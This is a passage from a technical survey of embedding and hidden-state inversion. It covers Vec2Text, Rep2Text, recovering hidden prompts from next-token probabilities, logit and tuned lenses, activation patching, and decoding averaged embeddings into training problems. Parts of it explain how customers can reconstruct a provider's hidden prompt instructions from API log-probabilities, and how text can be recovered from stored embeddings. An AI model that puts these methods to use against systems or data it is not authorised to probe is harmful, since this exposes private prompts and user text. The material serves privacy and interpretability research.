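| Vec2Text, 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% |
| Vec2Text, 20 corrections | 83.9 | 40.2% |
| Vec2Text, 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% |
| Vec2Text, 50 corrections and beam search | 97.3 | 92.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from re-encoding each guess. In a separate test with 50 corrections, the corrector recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, while a version trained without the guess's vector recovered 4.2%. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered, since Vec2Text recovered 50.0% of texts in 20 steps when it started from random tokens, compared with 51.6% from its usual first guess. The loop therefore relies heavily on the vector, although it recovered words that were frequent in the training data more often than rare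 ones.

### Length, subject matter and noise

These results come from texts much like the training data. Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on other collections, with vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. BLEU ranged from 95.5 for Quora questions, which average 16 tokens, to 14.5 for news articles cut off at 128 tokens. When Seputis and colleagues repeated the tests with the published weights, they got almost the same score on Quora (95.1) but lower scores on several other collections, such as 8.6 instead of 22.8 on biomedical texts. They suspect the original tests used different versions of the model and smaller samples.

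Longer texts are harder, but a mismatch with the training data can also make short ones hard. The only published Vec2Text model for ada-002 was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. On passages cut to 32 tokens, it recovered 4.8% exactly, whereas Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% for an unreleased model trained at that length. Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation. The same model did well on Quora questions, so shortness alone can't be the reason. The difference may be that the Quora questions were complete, while many of the cut passages stopped in the middle of a sentence, which was probably rare in training.

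Vec2Text needs to be adapted for much longer texts. *ctELM* (2026), a study of clinical-trial embeddings, used abstracts averaging 304 tokens. It retrained Vec2Text with a limit of 512 tokens, and also tried embedding and decoding each section of an abstract separately. The second method needs one vector per section, so it can't help someone who has only a single vector for the whole abstract.

Exact recovery also depends on the type of text. Among short texts of similar length, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly from text-embedding-3-small, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of code snippets. The rate for general instructions fell to 19.8% when a language model had reworded them. A language prior could explain these differences, since many health questions begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". But they ran no test with missing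 or mismatched vectors, so they can't say how much the prior contributed.

Passwords are a useful contrast because they are hard to guess from the patterns of ordinary language. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "josue12", and 4% of hard ones from ada-002 vectors. The decoder had not been trained specifically on passwords, so many of the recovered characters must have come from the vector.

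Noise is a simple defense. Morris and colleagues added a random number with standard deviation 0.01 to every coordinate of the GTR vectors. Search quality fell by about 2%, but BLEU dropped to 13% of its original value. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) explains why the correction loop suffers so much. If the encoder adds noise to every output, the target vector has noise ε₁ and the guess's vector has separate noise ε₂. With f(x̂) for the noise-free vector of the guess x̂, the corrector receives the difference

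(e − f(x̂)) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

Even when the guess is exactly right, its embedding differs from the target embedding by ε₁ − ε₂. With 768 coordinates and a standard deviation of 0.01, this difference typically has length √(2 × 768 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.39. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart, so the noise is larger than the differences that the last corrections depend on. Embedding the guess repeatedly and averaging the results would reduce ε₂ but not ε₁.

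### Inverting an encoder without training on it

Vec2Text needs millions of text–vector pairs from the encoder it inverts. Newer methods need fewer. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), ALGEN (2025) first trains a decoder for an encoder that the attacker controls. It then learns a linear map from the target encoder's vectors to the attacker's, which takes far fewer examples. Zero2Text (2026) doesn't train a decoder. A language model proposes sentences, and the system compares them with the target vector using a linear map that it updates as it queries the target encoder.

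Zero-shot methods can recover much of a text's vocabulary without recovering the text itself. ZSinvert, from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, uses a correction model that works on encoders it was not trained on. On vectors from the search encoder Contriever, its token F1 stayed between 48 and 53 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens, while cosine similarity fell from 80.6 to 72.7 on a scale of 100. Length may still affect word recovery despite the steady F1, because two long texts share more common words by chance than two short ones.

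### Rep2Text: from one hidden state to the preceding text

The encoders discussed so far produce vectors meant to represent whole texts, whereas a language model's hidden state at the last token helps predict the next token. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the preceding text a decoder can recover from this one state.

Their adapter turns the state h into k vectors for the decoding model. A two-layer network produces k candidates x̃₁ to x̃ₖ, and the adapter adds each to a copy of the original state:

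xᵢ = LN(Wₛh + gᵢx̃ᵢ)

Wₛ resizes the state if the two models have different widths and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The learned number gᵢ sets the weight of the i-th candidate, and LN is layer normalization. The k vectors enter the decoding model in place of token embeddings, followed by instructions to reveal the original text. Results were best when k equaled the number of tokens in the text, so Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each length, which in effect gives the decoder the length in advance.

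Training updated only the adapter, on 640,000 Wikipedia sequences, and left the decoding model frozen. The loss was the usual next-token loss with label smoothing, which spreads 7.5% of the target probability across the whole vocabulary to keep the decoder from becoming overconfident. Further training that also adjusted the decoding model raised the overlap scores by only 0.03 to 0.05.

The main measure is ROUGE-1, which combines the share of original words that appear in the output with the share of output words that appear in the original, regardless of order. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. With 16-token texts and a Llama-3.1-8B decoder, ROUGE-1 was 0.64 for states from Gemma-7B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B, 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B, each at its best layer. A larger decoder did not improve the score on Mistral states at layer 10, where Llama models with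 3 and 8 billion parameters both reached 0.52 and a Qwen model with 72 billion reached 0.51.

The best layer varied between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 was 0.46 at layer 5, peaked at 0.48 at layers 10 and 15, and fell to 0.40 at layer 30. Mistral's score peaked at layer 15 and Gemma's at layer 26 of 28. Later layers can contain more about the text because attention keeps bringing in information from other positions. But the last state has to hold all of that information in one vector and also prepare the next prediction.

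Recovery fell steadily with length. In the next table, the same model produced the states and decoded them. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rated whether the output had the right topic.

| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
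| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The number of matching words rises from about 5 of 8 to about 23 of 64, though their share falls. At 128 tokens and above, most of the matches are probably common words, since few adjacent pairs match.

The outputs show the influence of the decoder's language prior, as it kept the form of a Wikipedia entry but filled in plausible but wrong names and dates. It reconstructed "List of shipwrecks in September 1842" as a list for January 1840, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.8, and an article about the year 1825 in Wales as one about 1840, with a score of 0.91. It also changed "Rob James (singer)" to "Mark Jones (singer)".

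The model-based ratings can miss such errors. GPT-4.1-mini also scored whether people, places and organizations had survived, and it gave the "Mark Jones" output full marks, although its instructions reserved full marks for outputs with the same references. It also gave full marks to an output that replaced the rapper Tyler, the Creator with the producer Metro Boomin. An average entity score of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the names were right.

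To test whether the decoder used the states at all, Zhao and colleagues trained another adapter on states paired with unrelated texts. Token F1 fell from 0.477 to 0.091, so the decoder does use the states. But a decoder could pass this test with very little information from the state. If it learned only "opening of a biography of an American actor" from the state, it could easily beat 0.091 by writing "is an American actor" and a date of birth.

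Zhao and colleagues also adapted Vec2Text to last-token states from Mistral, with texts of up to 32 tokens. On Wikipedia, ROUGE-1 was 0.41 for Rep2Text and 0.38 for Vec2Text's first guess, and 50 rounds of correction did not improve that guess. They suggest that last-token states give less useful feedback than text embeddings. That seems plausible, because developers train text encoders to place similar texts close together, whereas a last-token state can change a lot when the likely next word changes.

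On short clinical summaries, which neither system had trained on, Rep2Text scored 0.37 and Vec2Text 0.14. Rep2Text kept its decoder frozen, which preserved the decoder's broad knowledge of language, whereas Vec2Text trained its whole decoder on Wikipedia. But a shared style may explain some of the gap, because Rep2Text used a Qwen decoder and a different Qwen model wrote the summaries. Rep2Text also invented details, including an implausible body mass index.

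### Decoding a summary instead of the original words

A decoder can also learn to write a summary instead of the original text. In *SemCSE-Multi*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) built an encoder that gives each scientific abstract a separate 150-number embedding for each of several aspects, such as the species or the method. They then froze the encoder and trained a decoder to turn each embedding into a one-sentence summary of its aspect.

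The set-up resembles Rep2Text but passes fewer vectors to the language model. A small network projects the embedding into five vectors, and five more vectors, the same for every input, serve as a learned instruction. Only the network and the instruction vectors are trained. The language model, either Llama 3 8B or a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, stays frozen.

Brinner and Zarrieß measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 6 means the decoder is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. For general hypotheses in invasion biology, the Llama decoder had a perplexity of 5.9 with the matching embedding, 22.5 with the embedding of another abstract, and 53.9 with no embedding. Even a wrong embedding helps, presumably because it indicates what kind of sentence to expect. It provides about 40% of the reduction in loss that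 the matching embedding does.

These figures don't show how accurate a summary would be if the decoder wrote it on its own, because perplexity is calculated with the correct earlier words supplied at each step. They also can't be compared directly with Rep2Text's scores, because Brinner and Zarrieß trained their encoder to place differently worded summaries of one abstract close together. That training favors discarding the exact wording, which Rep2Text is meant to recover.

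### Recovering a prompt from next-token probabilities

Many companies let customers use a language model without showing them its hidden states or the instructions at the start of its prompt. Customers may still be able to obtain next-token probabilities. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that these can be enough to recover much of a prompt.

They first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the model's probabilities before and after. Later in the text, the probabilities of likely tokens hardly differed, but those of many unlikely tokens still differed slightly, even 100 tokens after the replaced word. These small differences have almost no effect on what the model writes, but a decoder can use them.

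Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prediction is a list of 32,000 probabilities. The researchers took the logarithm of each probability, split the list into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers, passed each piece through a small network, and gave the results to a T5 model trained to write the prompt. This decoder recovered 26.6% of prompts exactly for Llama-2 7B, with a token F1 of 77.8. A similar decoder given only the model's written answers recovered none exactly. When the researchers applied the trained decoder to Llama-2 13B, token F1 dropped to 54.9.

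The list of probabilities is long, but it contains no more information than the final hidden state. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, proved this with a short argument. A model computes the score of token i as wᵢ · h, where h is the final hidden state and wᵢ is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Softmax then gives

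log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

The last term is the same for every token, so it disappears when we subtract the log-probability of a reference token r:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

Each such difference is a linear function of h. If h has D coordinates, D differences give the vector Ah, where the rows of the matrix A are the differences wᵢ − wᵣ. If A is invertible, Ah contains all the information in h. Someone who knows the unembedding matrix can solve for h, and a trained decoder can work from Ah without knowing A. Inverting log-probabilities is therefore the same problem as inverting the last token's state at the final layer, after normalization. Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some sets of D made A nearly impossible to invert. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of probabilities needed from 100,277 to roughly 4,600.

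The smaller size made it possible to use the predictions from several steps of the model's answer. For Llama 2 Chat, exact recovery of held-out prompts rose from 24.3% with one step to 40.5% with 16 and 51.1% with 64. On programming prompts from another dataset, it rose from 3.2% to 60.5%. Each later state is a new vector, computed after the model has added words that respond to the prompt and sometimes repeat it, and it can also draw on earlier positions through attention.

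### One vector, many vectors, and what a failure means

The contrast is even larger when the hidden states of the whole prompt are available. Rep2Text recovered about half the words of a 16-token text from one state at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. Thomas and colleagues used the states at every position to search token by token, checking each guess before moving on. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, their search made no errors up to layer 16 on prompts of up to 50 tokens.

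The single state almost surely identifies the text, including the half of the words that the decoder failed to recover. A Mistral-7B state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision, while 240 bits are enough to specify any 16-token text in a vocabulary of 32,000. When Zhao and colleagues increased the training data from 10,000 to 640,000 examples, BERTScore rose from 0.64 to 0.80, although the kind of state stayed the same.

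Vec2Text gives the clearest evidence that a weak decoder can cause failure. Given GTR vectors of 32-token texts, its first guesses recovered none of the texts exactly, but with corrections and beam search it recovered 92%. Elaasar and Lopes also used GTR vectors but recovered only 9.0% of their Wikipedia passages, which were shorter. They had trained on web passages and allowed only five corrections, without beam search. Since the encoder was the same, the difference must come mainly from the decoder, its search and the test texts.

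When a decoder reconstructs text poorly, it can be hard to tell whether the embedding lost information or was just unlike those the decoder was trained on. Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to 8 bits per number, and BLEU on one collection fell from 59.1 to 19.0 while search quality stayed the same. They attribute the drop to the loss of fine detail. But 768 numbers at 8 bits still hold 6,144 bits, and the decoder was not trained on rounded embeddings, so one that was might do much better.

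The same doubt applies to added noise. Two texts whose vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99 lie 0.14 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate also has a standard deviation of 0.01 along the line between them. The wrong text becomes the closer one only if the noise moves the vector more than 0.07 toward it, which is seven standard deviations and almost never happens. At a cosine similarity of 0.999, a little over two standard deviations are enough, so this noise can erase some fine distinctions, but it can't by itself explain why BLEU fell by 87%.

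Showing that information is gone requires evidence about the vectors, such as two different texts whose vectors are identical or differ by less than the noise. For example, averaging layer-0 embeddings loses word order, so two texts with the same words in different orders get the same vector. No decoder can recover the order from that vector, but one with a good language prior may still guess it correctly.

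## Placing embeddings in a language model's input and asking it to copy or explain them

Vec2Text and Rep2Text were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples or more to turn vectors into text. A chat model can already repeat or summarize a passage when prompted, so several groups of researchers have put vectors in place of the passage. The simplest version requires no training and uses the same model to produce and decode the vectors.

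### Continuing a text and copying it

As the "Thanks for all the" example showed, the remaining layers of a model continue a text rather than recover it. They also produce predictions from the states before the last position, so the state at "Thanks" gives a guess at the second word and the state at "for" gives a guess at the third. Even if every guess were right, the output would be "for all the fish", which is the text shifted by one place and missing its first word. Genₗ is therefore not the inverse of Embₗ. To recover "Thanks for all the", the model needs an instruction to copy and a mechanism that identifies the token behind each vector.

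Part of that mechanism is well understood. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. Suppose a model is repeating "Thanks for all the" and has just written "Thanks for". An earlier layer has recorded at the old "all" that the preceding token was "for", so an induction head at the new "for" attends to the old "all" and makes "all" more likely to come next. If vectors replace the original text, this works only when the lower layers can recover from them which token is at each position.

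In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the word as a unit. When they disabled the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B, the model began to paraphrase. It turned "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb" into "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". It could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it still copied lists of English words, which either kind of head can copy. A model asked to copy vectors could likewise return a paraphrase if the vectors convey the words' meaning but not their exact tokens.

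### Reading a single vector as a single token

The simplest readouts skip the prompt and turn one hidden state directly into a list of token probabilities. After layer l, a model normally adds the updates F from all later layers, normalizes the sum, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U:

logits = LN(hₗ + Fₗ₊₁ + … + F_L) W_U

The logit lens leaves out the remaining updates:

LogitLens(hₗ) = LN(hₗ) W_U

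The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which turns intermediate embeddings into guesses at the next token, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, these guesses usually became sensible well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, an intermediate guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". The top guess almost never matched the input token, even after the first layer, but the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands among 50,257 candidates, so some trace of it remained.

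In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, by contrast, the logit lens's top guess was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Depending on the model, a lens reading of "the" may therefore be left over from the input rather than a prediction. They also found that the lens favors some tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters differ from those of one with 12 billion by only 0.0068 bits.

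Leaving out the updates causes some of this bias, because they are not zero on average. Another cause is that the directions that represent something at one layer may represent something else at another. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation. No information would be lost, but the lens would show nonsense. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for both problems with a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ for each layer:

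TunedLensₗ(h) = LogitLens(Aₗh + bₗ)

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The correction matters most in the middle of the network. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a decoding accuracy for middle layers of 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens.

The tuned lens learns to produce a better next-token prediction, which doesn't help someone who wants to recover the input. One alternative is to compare the hidden state with the input embedding table instead of the unembedding matrix, though GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are normally one token into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At layer 15 of Llama-2-7B, the table row closest to the hidden state at the last piece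 belonged to the whole word more than 80% of the time. When they introduced typos instead, the closest row belonged to the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases, so a readout can return a sensible word that the text did not contain.

Both lenses also miss any information that doesn't correspond to a token. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and may rely on information that never ranks first.

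### Patching a hidden state into another prompt

Patching makes use of the model's ability to write whole sentences. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the source text and save the hidden state h at layer l.
2. If necessary, transform it with a function f, for instance to change its length.
3. Run the model, or a different one, on a second prompt that contains a placeholder such as "X", as far as layer k.
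4. Replace the placeholder's state at layer k with f(h), run the remaining layers, and generate text as usual.

Two groups published versions of this method in early 2024. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used prompts such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is a placeholder for the vector. In most experiments with Llama-2-70B-Chat, they put the same vector in five placeholders at layer 3 and began the model's answer with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They assumed that vectors from different layers are similar enough to exchange, because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

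One test of the method used descriptions of scenes from text-based games. The model received the hidden state at the last mention of an object and had to choose between two possible states of that object. It chose correctly in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better with hidden states from later layers. A linear classifier trained on 100 examples did about as well.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has run out of information. From a vector that encodes only "Mount Everest", it might write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction. To find out which words depend on the vector, they subtract each word's probability without the vector from its probability with it:

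relevance(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words, h) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

"Tourist" would get a low score because, once the sentence has begun, the word is about as likely without the vector as with it. But "Everest" might also score low, because it is the obvious word after "Mount". A low score therefore doesn't prove that the information was missing from the vector.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general scheme, with a free choice of prompt, layers, model and f. The logit lens is the special case in which k is the last layer and f changes nothing. One of the paper's prompts demonstrates copying with several random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token, and ends with the placeholder. From layer 10 upward, this prompt recovered the model's next-token prediction better than both lenses in all four models tested. At those layers,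 then, asking a model to copy the vector often produces the predicted next token rather than the current one.

At earlier layers, patching can recover the current word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that span several tokens, such as "unhappiness", and inserted the last token's state in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama-2-7B, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. The rate fell at later layers, and the model did not reproduce 22.6% of the words from any layer.

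Other prompts are used to extract facts. To extract the largest city of the United States, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the embedding at "States" and inserted it in place of X in "The largest city in X". This was significantly more accurate than a trained linear classifier on six of twelve such tasks. But they counted an answer as correct if it appeared for any choice of k, which gave the method dozens of attempts at each answer. They also point out that the layers after the insertion can add information. For example, the embedding may contain only the country's name, and the later layers may supply "New York".

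Results with newer models have been weaker. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) repeated six of the tasks with the same generous scoring. Average accuracy was 38% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 27% for Ministral-8B-Instruct, well below what the models achieved with the text alone. When they inserted Llama's layer-15 states only at the first layer, accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 4% to 22%.

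### Why the model can misread the vector

Hidden states get longer with depth. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyzed, their length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Layer normalization removes the extra length from the input to each attention or feedforward step, but the model adds the step's update to the unnormalized vector. An update of length 2 at right angles to a vector of length 2 turns it by 45 degrees. If the vector is 4.3 times as long, the same update turns it by only 13 degrees, so the lower layers can hardly process it. The first few updates replace most of the content of a vector that is much too short.

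*Self-explaining SAE features*, a 2024 blog post by Kharlapenko and colleagues, reports that the model's explanations depended heavily on the length of the inserted vector. The team took directions in Gemma 2B's hidden-state space that often stand for a recognizable concept, inserted them in place of "X", and asked the model what the word "X" meant. Short vectors gave contradictory explanations, and long ones gave definitions so general that they would fit almost any word. The best length differed between vectors. The answers were all fluent, so a reader can't tell from the wording that the length was wrong. Failures were easier to spot when the prompt asked the model to repeat "X" four times, because it usually produced a blank or the word "repeat".

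Even at the right length, a vector from layer 12 may point in a direction that means something different at layer 0, or nothing at all. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) shows that length and direction are separate problems, though it tested vectors translated from one model to another. The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the receiving model's own states. Rescaling them removed that gap, but the model still performed far worse than with its own states.

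A middle-layer vector also contains information beyond its own token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from one layer at a time and patched it into a prompt for a description. Vicuna 13B described the state from layers 1 and 2 as a country in the United Kingdom, from layer 5 as the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and from layer 6 as Diana herself. All three descriptions are reasonable, but none is the token "Wales". Patching in the vectors for all the tokens of a text could therefore produce repetitions, because each vector would also contain some information from the preceding text.

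Moving a vector to a different position can also cause problems. In GPT-2, a layer-0 embedding moved from the fourth position to the tenth still contains the position vector for the fourth unless someone replaces it. Llama models instead encode position in the attention calculation, which automatically uses the new position. But their middle-layer states may still contain traces of the old position, for example in information that attention gathered from neighboring words.

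If the embedding is inserted above layer 0, the placeholder letter "X" can still influence the output, because each newly generated token first passes through the lower layers, where it can attend to the states of "X". Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this is why their descriptions got worse after about layer 5. A reader who commented on *Self-explaining SAE features* had a similar problem, with explanations drifting toward letters of the alphabet, and got more consistent explanations by replacing "X" with the tokenizer's symbol for unknown text.

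### Rescaling, learned maps and light fine-tuning

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, compared several of these repairs. They took concept directions from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and inserted them at layer 0. They kept the model frozen and trained a small function f to make the correct description more likely. All vectors started with length 1.

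| What f does to the vector | Trained numbers | Loss on new vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.83 |
| Multiplies it by one number | 1 | 4.54 |
| Also adds a fixed vector | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Also adds a low-rank matrix product | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Multiplies it by a full matrix and adds a fixed vector | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

Rescaling all vectors by the same factor hardly reduces the loss, whereas adding a fixed vector gives about 85% of the largest reduction achieved. That vector is the same for every input, so it can't contain information about a particular one. When Pepper and colleagues applied the trained function to a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Much of the reduction in loss therefore comes from learning what a typical label looks like.

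They also tested whether the descriptions identified the right topic, using vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]". With six attempts per vector, the untrained method found the right Wikipedia topic 1.3% of the time, the scale factor and fixed vector together 79.4%, and the full matrix 93.7%. A fixed vector alone would give every topic much the same description, so most of this success must come from the inserted vectors. The full matrix did well here because over 90% of the variation among the topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions. The concept directions spread over nearly the whole space, and on those the full matrix memorized its training examples, with a loss of 0.64 on them but 1.74 on new ones.

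Topic vectors and concept directions are cleaner than the hidden states of ordinary text. Pepper and colleagues tested ordinary states with questions that have an unstated intermediate step, such as the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*. The trained function produced the missing name, here Plato, for 91.0% of 500 questions, and the untrained method did so for 56.4%. But each method generated ten descriptions at every layer and token, and a question counted as a success if any one of them contained the name. On questions where both methods succeeded, the name appeared in only 4.26% of individual descriptions with the trained function and 0.38% without it.

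Light fine-tuning changes the decoding model as well as the vector. Pepper and colleagues identified the right topic 81.6% of the time with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, and 82.9% of the time with a learned map. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning clearly beats untrained patching. Trained verbalizers, which answer questions about vectors, build on this approach. All these comparisons measure descriptions, so they don't show how well any of the repairs would restore exact wording.

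For exact wording, it matters what the map learns to produce. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) feeds last-layer states back into a model's input so that it can continue reasoning without writing words. It computes a matrix Wₐ that, up to a constant factor, minimizes

‖W_out Wₐ − W_in‖²

where each row of W_out is the direction that predicts a token and the same row of W_in is that token's input embedding. This turns a prediction of "fish" into something close to the embedding of "fish", which is what a model needs in order to continue. For copying, the target is wrong, since the state at "the" in "Thanks for all the" should become the embedding of "the". *LaTER* (2026) replaced a similar formula with a learned map in Qwen3-14B, but it trains that map through the reasoning and answer that follow, so it too has no reason to recover the input.

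### One text at two depths

Suppose we give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the prompt "Repeat the following text exactly:" followed by four vectors for "Thanks for all the". If these are the layer-0 vectors, the model performs the same calculation as if we had typed the words. It should copy them, and if it doesn't, the problem is the prompt or the model's ability to copy. Jayaraman and colleagues also insert their vectors at layer 0, although theirs are averages of vectors from two texts.

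Now suppose we take the four vectors from layer 12 instead and insert them in the same places at layer 0. The output could take several forms:

| Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Thanks for all the | The model identified the tokens, or completed a familiar phrase |
| Thank you for everything | The vectors conveyed the meaning but not the exact tokens |
| for all the fish | The model treated each vector as the token it predicts |
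| Thanks thanks for thanks for all | Each vector brought its context along |
| repeat repeat repeat | The vectors had little effect, and the model copied from the instruction |
| A fluent sentence about something else | The model misread the vectors and relied on its language prior |

A correct copy of a well-known phrase is weak evidence, because the model could complete the phrase from one or two recognizable words. The same test with "lemon Tuesday copper seven" would be more convincing, since knowing English is little help in guessing those words.

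If the copy fails, we can shrink the vectors to the usual length of layer-0 embeddings and try again. Success would mean that length was the main problem. If rescaling doesn't help, we can train an affine map on other texts to turn layer-12 states into the embeddings of their own tokens. If the model then copies new texts correctly, the layer-12 vectors already contained the token identities, but in directions that the lower layers could not use. Inserting the vectors at layer 12 would avoid the mismatch in length and direction, but the lower layers would still process the placeholders, and the vectors would bypass any copying heads there. This might make copying harder, because the heads that copy whole words were mostly in the early and middle layers of the models that Feucht and colleagues studied.

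The token-by-token search by Thomas and colleagues recovers prompts from deeper layers of the same model, so even if all of these attempts failed, that would not show that layer 12 had lost the text.

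## Averaged and other artificial embeddings: when regeneration gives coherent text

The average of two texts' embeddings almost never corresponds to an actual text, so there is usually no original to check the decoder's output against, as there is when the hidden states come from a real text. The output can still be judged on whether it is coherent and whether it relates to the two source texts. Jayaraman and colleagues at IBM Research decode such averages to produce training data.

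### Averaging two mathematics problems

Their aim is to improve a small "student" model by fine-tuning it on new problems that a larger "teacher" model writes. If the teacher works from randomly chosen examples, it mostly produces more of the common kinds, so the team looks for kinds that the existing examples hardly cover. The starting point is MetaMathQA, a collection of about 400,000 mathematics problems that had already been part of the students' fine-tuning data. The procedure has six steps:

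1. Add up each problem's layer-0 token embeddings, with a weight for each token, and compress the sum to two or three numbers. These numbers are the problem's position on a map.
2. Slide a rectangular window over the map and note where it contains few problems. For Granite 3, an IBM model, most windows contained 30 to 50 problems, and about 1,000 contained fewer than ten.
3. Choose two problems from opposite sides of a sparse window.
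4. Average their embedding sequences position by position.
5. Append the result to a prompt that asks the student to copy or rephrase its input.
6. Give the student's output and both source problems, with their answers, to the teacher (Mistral-Large), which writes a new problem and its solution.

For step 4, let H₁ and H₂ be the layer-0 matrices of the two problems, with one row per token, and let w₁ and w₂ contain one attention weight per token. The averaged matrix is

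A = ½ [pad(w₁ ⊙ H₁) + pad(w₂ ⊙ H₂)]

⊙ multiplies each row by its weight, and "pad" adds rows of zeros to the shorter matrix until both have the same number of rows, so problems of 40 and 60 tokens give a matrix with 60 rows. The student then computes Gen(Emb(P); A), where P is the copy prompt and the semicolon joins the two sequences. The prompt includes an instruction not to solve the problem and ends with "Input:", and the rows of A come directly after it.

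The map only helps to find sparse regions, and the student never decodes a point on it. A good position on the map doesn't make A readable, because shuffling the rows of A would leave its position unchanged but would surely change what the student writes. The position is also uncertain, because the experiments used t-SNE, a nonlinear compression method. A linear method would place A exactly halfway between the two source problems, but t-SNE is likely to place it only roughly halfway.

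### What the accuracy gains measure

Jayaraman and colleagues fine-tuned three students on 500, 1,000 or 4,500 new problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. For comparison, they had the teacher write the same number of problems from randomly chosen examples. Each pair of accuracies below lists random selection first and the embedding-based method second.

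| Test | Student | Before | 500 problems | 1,000 problems | 4,500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Granite 3 8B Code | 0.55 | 0.761 / 0.782 | 0.761 / 0.790 | 0.773 / 0.790 |
| GSM8K | Granite 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.786 / 0.824 | 0.786 / 0.806 | 0.785 / 0.810 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 0.354 | 0.354 / 0.620 | 0.558 / 0.725 | 0.723 / 0.746 |
| MATH | Granite 3 8B Code | 0.18 | 0.225 / 0.249 | 0.230 / 0.266 | 0.240 / 0.282 |
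| MATH | Granite 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.280 / 0.342 | 0.357 / 0.321 | 0.357 / 0.361 |
| MATH | Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.214 / 0.244 | 0.225 / 0.244 | 0.229 / 0.248 |

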